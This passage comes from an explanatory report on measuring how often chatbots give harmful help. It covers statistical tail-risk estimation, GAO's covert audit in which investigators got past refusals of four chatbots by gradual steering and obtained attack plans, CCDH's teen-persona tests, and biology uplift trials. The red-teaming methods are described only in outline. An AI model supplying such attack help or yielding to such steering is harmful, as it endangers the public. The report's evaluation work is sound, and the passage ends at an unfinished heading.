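Even a very low failure rate can matter for a popular chatbot. If users send a million risky requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chatbot will give one harmful reply a day on average. A tester using ordinary sampling would need about a million tries to find such a failure.

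Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that sampling only a few replies per request can miss harmful ones. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, each as a single message with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

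These results support the view that repeated tries alone can defeat a refusal, but they took thousands of tries, and a conversation has perhaps ten turns. They also depend heavily on how accurately the judge labels replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful reply within 10,000 tries, even from a model that never gave one.

Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample replies from that, and correct for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model writes reply $x$, $q(x)$ is the same probability for the unsafe version, and $h(x)$ is the judge's verdict of 0 or 1, the estimated rate from $m$ replies is

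$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Sampling from an unsafe version of a model can show how often the original would give a harmful reply, if each harmful reply is weighted by how much less likely the original is to write it. A reply that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a reply. If half the samples are harmful and each has that weight, the estimate for the original model is 0.05%. In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

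The result is an estimate with no guaranteed margin of error. If the unsafe version rarely writes the harmful replies the original would write, a limited sample will tend to miss them and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. This is a concern for C3LLM too, because its bounds rest on 100 fixed wordings for each target.

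Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid sampling error altogether. All of a model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches wherever the model picks the next piece of text. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If the bakery's assistant could leak the recipe by making three choices with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, that leak has a probability of

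$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.0001$$

Finding this branch proves that the assistant leaks the recipe at least 0.01% of the time. Finding another leak with a probability of 0.003% raises that minimum to 0.013%. This lower bound is certain if the judge is right, whereas a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. A random sample of 1,000 replies would have about an 88% chance of containing neither leak.

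The full tree is far too large to search, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal representations to guess which branches are likely to turn harmful. A bad guess wastes time and makes the bound lower than it could be, but the bound remains true. Once the judge labels the beginning of a reply harmful, the search stops exploring that branch and counts every continuation as harmful.

They tested the method on small open-weight models, one fixed prompt at a time. Ordinary sampling found no failures, so its lower bound was always zero. The tree search usually gave a positive lower bound, from about $10^{-34}$ to just over one in a million. The lowest of these have no practical meaning, since nobody will ever send a prompt $10^{34}$ times, but the highest could matter for a prompt that many people send. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because both methods had a budget of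 only 1,000 pieces of text. Judging by the upper bounds in the results, that allowed about 11 to 95 sampled replies. But even hundreds of thousands of samples could easily have missed failures this rare.

In most of the experiments, the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so a reply could count as harmful for mentioning one in passing. The method also needs the probability of each piece of text, which the makers of commercial models may not reveal. A lower bound of one in a billion doesn't show that a model is safe, because the true rate may be far higher. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. Conversations would be harder still, because each new user message would depend on which branch the last reply had taken.

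*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a sample of prompts to calculate an upper limit that the risk from a model with a guardrail will stay below with high probability. The guardrail is a classifier that checks each claim as the model writes it, and the system rewrites any claim classified as unsafe. The limit applies to single prompts, not conversations, and Kang and colleagues define risk as the guardrail's own score for the finished reply. If the guardrail fails to flag a harmful reply, the reply reaches the user and the calculation counts it as safe.

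## Covert tests and audits of public chatbots

Many of the experiments described so far tested a model without the filters and account monitoring of a commercial chatbot. Auditors test the finished product by using it as a customer would. If they do so covertly, the company can't prepare for the test or treat the account differently. But the auditors can't see which safeguard a message triggered, and the company may change the model during the audit. Each attempt also takes a person's time, which limits the number of attempts.

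### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), a report dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO did this work, which is unusual for a government auditor, because Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy.

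The investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an attacker wants to cause mass casualties with an explosive device, and the other two to a scenario in which the attacker wants to cause economic damage through the electrical grid. Random assignment kept the investigators from pairing a scenario with the chatbot they expected to fail, but the results still can't be used to compare all four chatbots because none faced both scenarios.

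Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, which were the consumer models available at the time. The GPT-5 series includes several models of different strength, so it is unclear which of them GAO tested. An auditor who uses a chatbot as a customer may not be able to find out which model answered, since the company decides that.

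All four chatbots gave the investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack, including specific targets and methods. Each did so in less than 12 hours of testing, though GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Twelve hours is much longer than the 30 minutes per target that Scale AI's testers had in 2024, and it leaves room for many failed attempts.

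Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both chatbots in the explosives scenario refused at first but eventually produced what GAO's investigators wanted. In the grid scenario, one chatbot refused to help obtain materials but later helped. The investigators got past the refusals with common jailbreak techniques, including gradual steering.

Some safeguards took effect only after the user had the information. Both chatbots in the grid scenario later removed material they had supplied. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were a safety measure or an error. Another company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. A late suspension may stop a user from getting more help, but the user still has any answers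 they copied.

### How GAO checked the answers

GAO checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, who directs the agency's information technology and cybersecurity audits, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that investigators showed a chatbot's instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. Experts also told GAO that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

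These checks are better evidence than most verdicts in the laboratory experiments, because a bomb squad commander is much more likely than an automated judge to notice instructions that wouldn't work.

GAO called the plans "largely viable", though they contained some mistakes. One plan gave a date that didn't match the event it relied on, and other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two explosives plans were "free of hallucinations" and that the problems were in the grid plans. But the mistaken date was probably in an explosives plan, because FedScoop reports that only two of the four plans named an exact date and time, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that both explosives plans did. Walsh may have been thinking only of the technical instructions.

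An attacker could discover a wrong date or a bad map by checking it, as GAO did, so these mistakes don't make the plans useless. But GAO didn't establish that the attacks would succeed. It assessed whether the information could assist planning, left some instructions untested and changed some of its checks for safety reasons. GAO also said that whether a real attack succeeded would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots supplied. Walsh similarly told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user.

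GAO withheld the prompts, the exact methods used to bypass the safeguards and the instructions that the chatbots produced. It also didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan. Walsh said there was "rigorous internal debate" about publishing the research. Withholding this material was right, but outsiders can't see how much of the conversations' content came from the investigators, and one of the companies raised this objection.

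### How much the chatbots contributed

OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The complaint has some basis because, according to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' replies but also drew on outside sources and their own experience. GAO answered that it set out to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously, and pointed to further detail in its methodology. It added that ChatGPT ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

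That answer shows that the chatbots contributed, but not how much. An expert who gets incomplete instructions from a chatbot may be able to work out the rest, but a beginner might not. The result of GAO's test would be more alarming if the investigators had added nothing of their own, and less so if they had filled gaps or corrected mistakes that would have stopped a beginner.

Anthropic raised a related objection, that GAO couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison with what the investigators could have found without a chatbot. GAO accepted that such a comparison would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure whether chatbots make an attacker faster.

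GAO is less careful in its own summary, where it acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The "weeks or months" were not measured, because nobody carried out the same task with a search engine. The claim may well be true, since chatbots quickly collect and organise scattered information. This test doesn't demonstrate it, but controlled trials with human participants can.

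Anthropic also objected to any comparison between the products. GAO agreed that its tests covered a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support a ranking of the four chatbots. The report therefore doesn't show that one company's chatbot is safer than another's.

### What OpenAI found when it replayed the requests

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google noted that GAO had used earlier models. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that GAO tested an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since made considerable improvements, including in its GPT-6 models.

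OpenAI gave the most specific account. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and sent the same prompts to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and that Astra refused all three prompts.

If those three were the only bad responses among the 325, less than 1% of ChatGPT's replies broke OpenAI's policies. GAO can still be right to count the test as a failure, because it asked whether its investigators ended up with usable information, and a few bad replies may be enough for that. Walsh recalled a similar exchange with one company, presumably OpenAI, about more than 300 prompts. The company said about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators still got the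 information they were after.

The low count may also reflect how OpenAI defines a bad reply. If a customer assembles the bakery's recipe from 20 answers about flour, ovens and fillings, and only one breaks a rule, the bakery could truthfully report that 95% of its assistant's answers were acceptable. Refusing the three requests that drew bad responses would have spoiled GAO's plan if it depended mainly on those responses, but would have made much less difference if it depended mainly on acceptable ones.

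The old requests aren't adapted to Astra's replies, so the replay may make Astra look safer than it is. The 2024 human jailbreaks that Song and colleagues replayed against GPT-5 had the same limitation. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and GAO's report contains no independent verification of it. The replay is reasonable evidence that Astra handles those particular requests better, but a new covert test would be much stronger evidence about its safety.

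SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, explained the result differently, saying that it moderates accounts according to risk and that the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. GAO's result therefore may not apply to every Grok user. But the explanation is a weak defence of the product, because an attacker in the United States can also pay for an account.

Google said it expects users to follow its policy against using Gemini to produce output that enables dangerous activities. Such a rule can justify suspending an account, but it won't deter a person planning a bombing. Anthropic's reply was more useful. The company said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail, and it asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen the safeguards. Disclosing those details confidentially would let a company fix the weakness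 without showing the public how to exploit it.

### When the user makes the danger obvious

GAO's investigators worked around the safeguards, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN tested how chatbots respond when a user shows many warning signs. According to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tested ten chatbots with scenarios ranging from school shootings to synagogue bombings.

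SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* reports that there were 18 scenarios. In each one, the supposed teenager began with questions that suggested mental distress, then asked about places to target and about weapons. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, adds that the messages included clues such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them.

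| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of tests |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| DeepSeek | Helped in 96% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Replika, Character.AI | Helped in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 68% |

Claude's figure comes from AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. The company also reports that the testing took place in November and December 2025 and produced 720 responses. If every chatbot gave the same number of responses, each gave 72, which fits the other published percentages well. For example, 70 out of 72 is 97%, and 69 out of 72 is 96%.

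Each chatbot gave 72 responses, so the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for Claude's refusal rate is about 56% to 79%. Perplexity never refused, so the upper end of its interval is 5%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than these intervals show because several responses belong to the same scenario, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap. Unlike GAO's test, this audit gave every chatbot the same scenarios, so it supports comparisons, at least between the versions available in late 2025.

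When the user's motive was visible, ASIS International reports, Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses and often suggested a crisis line. At least one chatbot could therefore often connect a question about a location with what the user had said before. Perplexity and Meta AI received the same clues but almost never acted on them. Walsh said of GAO's test that working out the morals or motive behind a question is currently beyond this technology, which may still be true when the user hides his motive.

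Claude refused 68% of the requests but discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, so at least 8% of its responses discouraged the user without refusing. A warning attached to an answer may matter to a troubled teenager who is having second thoughts, but it won't matter much to someone who has already decided on violence.

Unlike the earlier messages in a gradual jailbreak, which make a dangerous request look harmless, those in this audit made an ordinary-looking request look dangerous. A model that reads the whole conversation should therefore have become more careful. This problem also needs a different remedy, because making a model harder to trick won't help much if it ignores an undisguised threat.

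A good control would be to send the same questions about places and weapons without the worrying messages before them. If a chatbot answered both versions equally often, those messages would not be affecting whether it answered. If it refused both, its low rate of assistance would come from refusing the whole subject, and it might also refuse to help hunters or people planning a school visit.

The percentages aren't rates of catastrophic responses, because CCDH counted advice on targets and weapons as help, and some of that advice may be as easy to find with a search engine or a map. Like GAO's audit, CCDH's didn't compare the chatbots with such sources. But even modest help may matter for an attack that takes little skill. CCDH also called Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, "uniquely unsafe" for endorsing violence. Most of the other chatbots gave practical help without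 doing so.

### An expert's account and a test between rivals

The explosives in GAO's test were familiar enough for a bomb squad commander to judge, but very few people could judge a biological weapon. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has spent years testing AI systems, may be one of them. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), he told the *New York Times* that some chatbots gave him detailed answers that combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning, including the identification of vulnerable targets.

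The combination of science and planning he describes is worth taking seriously because, as the article notes, scientific protocols are now widely available online. If the facts are already public, a chatbot may contribute mainly by adapting them to a user's purpose.

His account is still a single case, and it doesn't show how many requests the chatbots refused or answered badly. It also doesn't show what a novice would get, because an expert knows which questions to ask and can notice when an answer is wrong. The account justifies a proper test of the same capability with people who lack his training.

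In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to the Romanian news article *Cat de periculoase sunt informatiile transmise de ChatGPT*, they gave the models tasks that invited misuse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied information about explosives, biological agents and weak points in sports arenas.

Companies have an incentive to look hard for failures in a rival's product, so testing each other's products is more demanding than testing their own. They also compete for customers, so an unflattering result needs as much scrutiny as any other. In this case, both companies published their findings, which gave each a chance to dispute the other's.

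The results do not establish what ordinary users would have received, because the public products had additional filters. Anthropic maintained that safeguards outside the model could prevent many of the misuse scenarios, which is plausible. GAO's later test shows that those safeguards can fail too, but not how much protection they add, because GAO tested newer models with different prompts. Measuring that would require running the same conversations against the same model with the filters on and then off, which a tester can't do without the company's cooperation.

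### From a failure to a failure rate

GAO's test shows that all four products could fail on at least one dangerous task. A single failure refutes a claim that a chatbot's safeguards always prevent this kind of help, however many other requests it refuses. Because the investigators used the public products, the companies also can't reply that their filters would have caught the problem.

The test provides very little information about how often the safeguards fail. GAO made one attempt per chatbot, pursuing a single scenario for up to 12 hours, and each attempt succeeded. For one success in one attempt, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Treating the four chatbots as a random sample of a single population would narrow the interval to about 40% to 100%, but they are four different products and GAO chose them for their popularity.

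Even that wide interval would apply only to attempts by investigators with similar skill, time and persistence. The chance that a single message gets a harmful reply is evidently far lower, if OpenAI's count of three bad responses in 325 is right. The interval also wouldn't apply to the share of real conversations that end in a harmful reply, because most people never ask for such help. CCDH's percentages are based on many more responses, but they too come from scenarios that the researchers designed to be alarming.

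A covert audit could estimate a failure rate if several investigators repeated each scenario many times on every chatbot, with a fixed time limit. Fifty attempts at each of GAO's two scenarios on all four chatbots would make 400 attempts. At 12 hours each, they could take up to 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. A comparison group with only a search engine would add to that time.

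The chatbots would probably change before a larger audit was finished. GAO tested them in the spring and released its report in November, by which time OpenAI had moved from the GPT-5 series to GPT-6. A larger audit would need enough investigators to finish within weeks, and GAO or another auditor would have to repeat it after major releases. Otherwise companies can respond, as all four did here, that they have improved the product since it was tested.

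## Trials of whether chatbot answers help people cause harm

GAO's investigators obtained attack plans from four chatbots, but their test couldn't show how much the chatbots had helped because it had no comparison group working without a chatbot. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare how many in each group succeed.

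### How an uplift trial works

Suppose the bakery wants to know whether its assistant makes people better bakers. It recruits 100 beginners and randomly assigns 50 to use the assistant and the internet, and 50 to use the internet alone. If people chose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the assistant and do better because they are keener. Judges then taste the cakes without knowing who baked them. If 15 people succeed with the assistant and 10 without, the success rates are 30% and 20%, which gives a difference of 10 percentage points and a risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) of 1.5.

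Before the trial starts, the researchers name a primary endpoint, the one result that will decide the main question. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report only those that favoured the assistant.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless work that needs similar skills. The results are informative only to the extent that the proxy resembles the real task. If a beginner completes the proxy task with all the equipment provided, that doesn't show that they could make a weapon.

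### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions there. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could teach novices, not how well those safeguards work.

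The participants used only harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

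| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the primary endpoint. The p-value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

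Some of the other results suggest more benefit from the models. The group that used them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The difference in cell-growing success narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among regular attenders (p = 0.025). The second result deserves less weight because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that a low p-value will occur by chance.

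### Why nine completions leave the question open

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks. Two more completions in the group that had models would have given it the higher completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with any effect from cutting completions by three quarters to more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The experts and practised forecasters they surveyed also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. Because the tasks proved so hard, the trial had little statistical power, meaning the chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds,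 raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a participant with access to language models would be about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a participant without access. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The estimated probability that language models help at all is 85.5%. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it provides a reasonable best guess rather than a confirmed finding.

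This trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large benefit per task from the models of mid-2025. It can't distinguish between no benefit and a substantial one, so it doesn't prove that chatbots give novices no help in the laboratory. Even a modest benefit could matter if many people tried. Of 1,000 people like those in the internet group, about 66 would complete the central tasks. With a chatbot, about 87 would, if the statistical model's estimated ratio of 1.32 for those tasks is right.

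### What went wrong in the conversations

The low completion rates seem at first to show that most people had the right information but lacked the hands-on skill to use it. In the DNA task, 60 people in the group with models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

The participants' chats and notebooks suggest something different. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is a joint analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

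| Stage of the DNA task | People in the group with models |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Choosing the pieces takes a careful comparison of sequences on a computer and no manual skill, but the models often made mistakes that a beginner has no easy way to notice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

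Of the 29 people who started with the right pieces and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. If everyone who requested materials had succeeded at that rate, correct advice would have raised the number of completions from 12 to about 25. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed even with correct advice.

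They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect a new trial to find more uplift, but it can't replace one, because better advice helps only if people follow it and do the work properly. No wet-lab trial with 2026 models was known in October 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues, writing on 6 November, still treat such trials as yet to happen.

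### Much larger gains at a computer

Models help novices far more with answering questions than with handling cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both medicine and weapons. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

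A ratio like this doesn't measure how well anyone did, because a rise from 5% to 20% and one from 20% to 80% are both fourfold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices with models scored 28% and expert virologists without them scored 22%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison was uneven.

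The design was also looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants, who could program, mostly did one long task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would lack. A few found some of the questions posted online, but Zhang and colleagues either reduced the effect on the results or judged it to be small.

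The two studies used similar models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer technology can't explain why only one found a large gain. The difference in tasks is a likelier explanation. A written task requires only a correct answer, but lab work can fail even with a correct protocol, because cells get contaminated, someone uses the wrong reagent, or errors accumulate over eight weeks.

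About 90% of the participants in the computer study reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Much of that information is legitimate science, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% got a catastrophic response. But it does suggest that something other than refusals limited the novices.

### Experiments with attack plans

Other trials ask people to write a plan for an attack and have experts grade it. The plan covers the whole operation, including choosing a target and avoiding the police, but participants don't have to show that any part of it would work.

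RAND ran the best-known early experiment of this type. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed 15 teams, most of them with experience in strategy, biology and language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, $b$, and operational feasibility, $o$, and RAND combined the scores as a geometric mean:

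$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{b \times o}$$

A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a viability of 3, below the ordinary average of 5. The lower score is appropriate because perfect biology is useless if the attackers have no realistic way to carry out the rest of the plan.

The plans made with models were not significantly more viable than those made without them. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with. That conclusion was too strong, because the comparison group had four teams. They acknowledge that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model, and that they didn't measure how far the models fell short. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, rightly warned readers not to treat the findings as conclusive.

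*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights. They recruited people with limited training in the relevant science to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model Amazon had not yet released.

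The study looks for two kinds of help. Generative uplift is the advantage of writing a plan with the model from the start. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people write a plan without the model on one day and revise it with the model on the next. The design is weaker for revisionist uplift because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement could come from the second day of work.

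Model-assisted plans sometimes received ratings equivalent to an expert's instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can give excellent instructions without providing uplift if people with a search engine would have written an equally good plan. Amazon has an interest in the result, as any developer does when it tests its own model, but the published criteria make the test easier to challenge.

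### What the developers report

Anthropic has run its own trials with novices. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. However, earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants, and a few unusually able people could change the result of such a small trial.

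In its June 2026 system card, a safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nonetheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The trials with novices neither support nor contradict Anthropic's assessment, because well-resourced groups would already have the money, equipment and trained staff to act on advice that a beginner could not use.

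OpenAI argues for caution more because it cannot rule out an effect than because it has measured one. Gupta and colleagues criticise earlier internal evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on expert opinion without control groups, random assignment or statistical thresholds set in advance. They also cite a review of how developers report chemical and biological tests, in which no model report met all the criteria. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of what the companies say about uplift.

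SFist reports that when biosecurity experts told the *New York Times* about alarming answers from chatbots, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. This may be consistent with Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5, which concerns a model without its safeguards. But showing that the answers don't enable harm requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and the fact that the information is public can't replace that comparison.

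### Why explosives and cybercrime differ from biology

Biology experiments fail for reasons that are hard to see, and each attempt can take days. Making explosives involves fewer steps. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that written guidance can help a determined person achieve more than experts assume. However, he did this long before chatbots existed, so the case also suggests that a model may add less where older sources are already good enough.

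A trial with explosives would be hard to run ethically. Active Site could replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one, but it is less obvious what could replace a bomb and still test the difficult parts. The evidence on explosives therefore comes mainly from expert checks like GAO's, which have no comparison group.

For cybercrime, researchers could safely give volunteers a realistic task on an isolated network. An attacker needs no materials and gets feedback within seconds, because a program either runs or returns an error that he can paste into the chat. But the most capable models can now carry out much of the work themselves, and a trial in which people only ask for advice would miss that. What a model can do alone may soon matter more for cyberattacks than how much people learn from it.

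### Is the obstacle information or skill?

Sceptics argue that chatbots mostly repeat public information, and that the main obstacle for an attacker is a lack of skill, materials or will. Mouton and colleagues found that the troubling answers models gave in 2023 generally matched what was on the internet. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors reviewed research on AI and biological risk. They found the existing studies speculative or methodologically immature, and found no sign of an immediate risk from current language models. Cohere develops language models, but the criticism of the studies is fair.

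The computer study is the best evidence against the claim that public information makes a chatbot redundant. Its comparison group had full internet access and plenty of time but still did far worse. The models did much of the work of finding the relevant facts, evaluating them and applying them to a specific problem.

The claim about skill has more support. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. According to Mouton and colleagues, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to use botulinum toxin failed because the cult didn't understand the bacterium that produces the toxin.

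Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Their estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
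| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Active Site's trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher. But about 93% of that group failed to complete the three central tasks. Learning each skill separately seems much easier than performing a whole sequence correctly.

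People who worry more about chatbots think that a chatbot can supply some of the missing skill by diagnosing each failed attempt. It can also raise problems that the user hasn't thought of. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the *New York Times* that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist.

Brent and McKelvey tried this kind of conversation with three models from 2024 and report that all of them gave accurate guidance on recreating a live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They posted their paper, a forceful reply to RAND's reassuring result of 2024, in June 2025, and RAND itself published it that December. The paper shows that the models could put much of the necessary knowledge into words. It doesn't show uplift, because the study had no novices and no comparison group, and Brent and McKelvey could recognise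 a good answer themselves.

These trials can't show how the need to obtain materials, or an intent to cause harm, would affect the results. Active Site gave participants a stocked laboratory and paid them to attend. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and avoid attention, so a completion rate of 5% or 6% may overstate what a lone novice could do. But an attacker could also take longer than the eight weeks participants had.

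### Whether more turns helped

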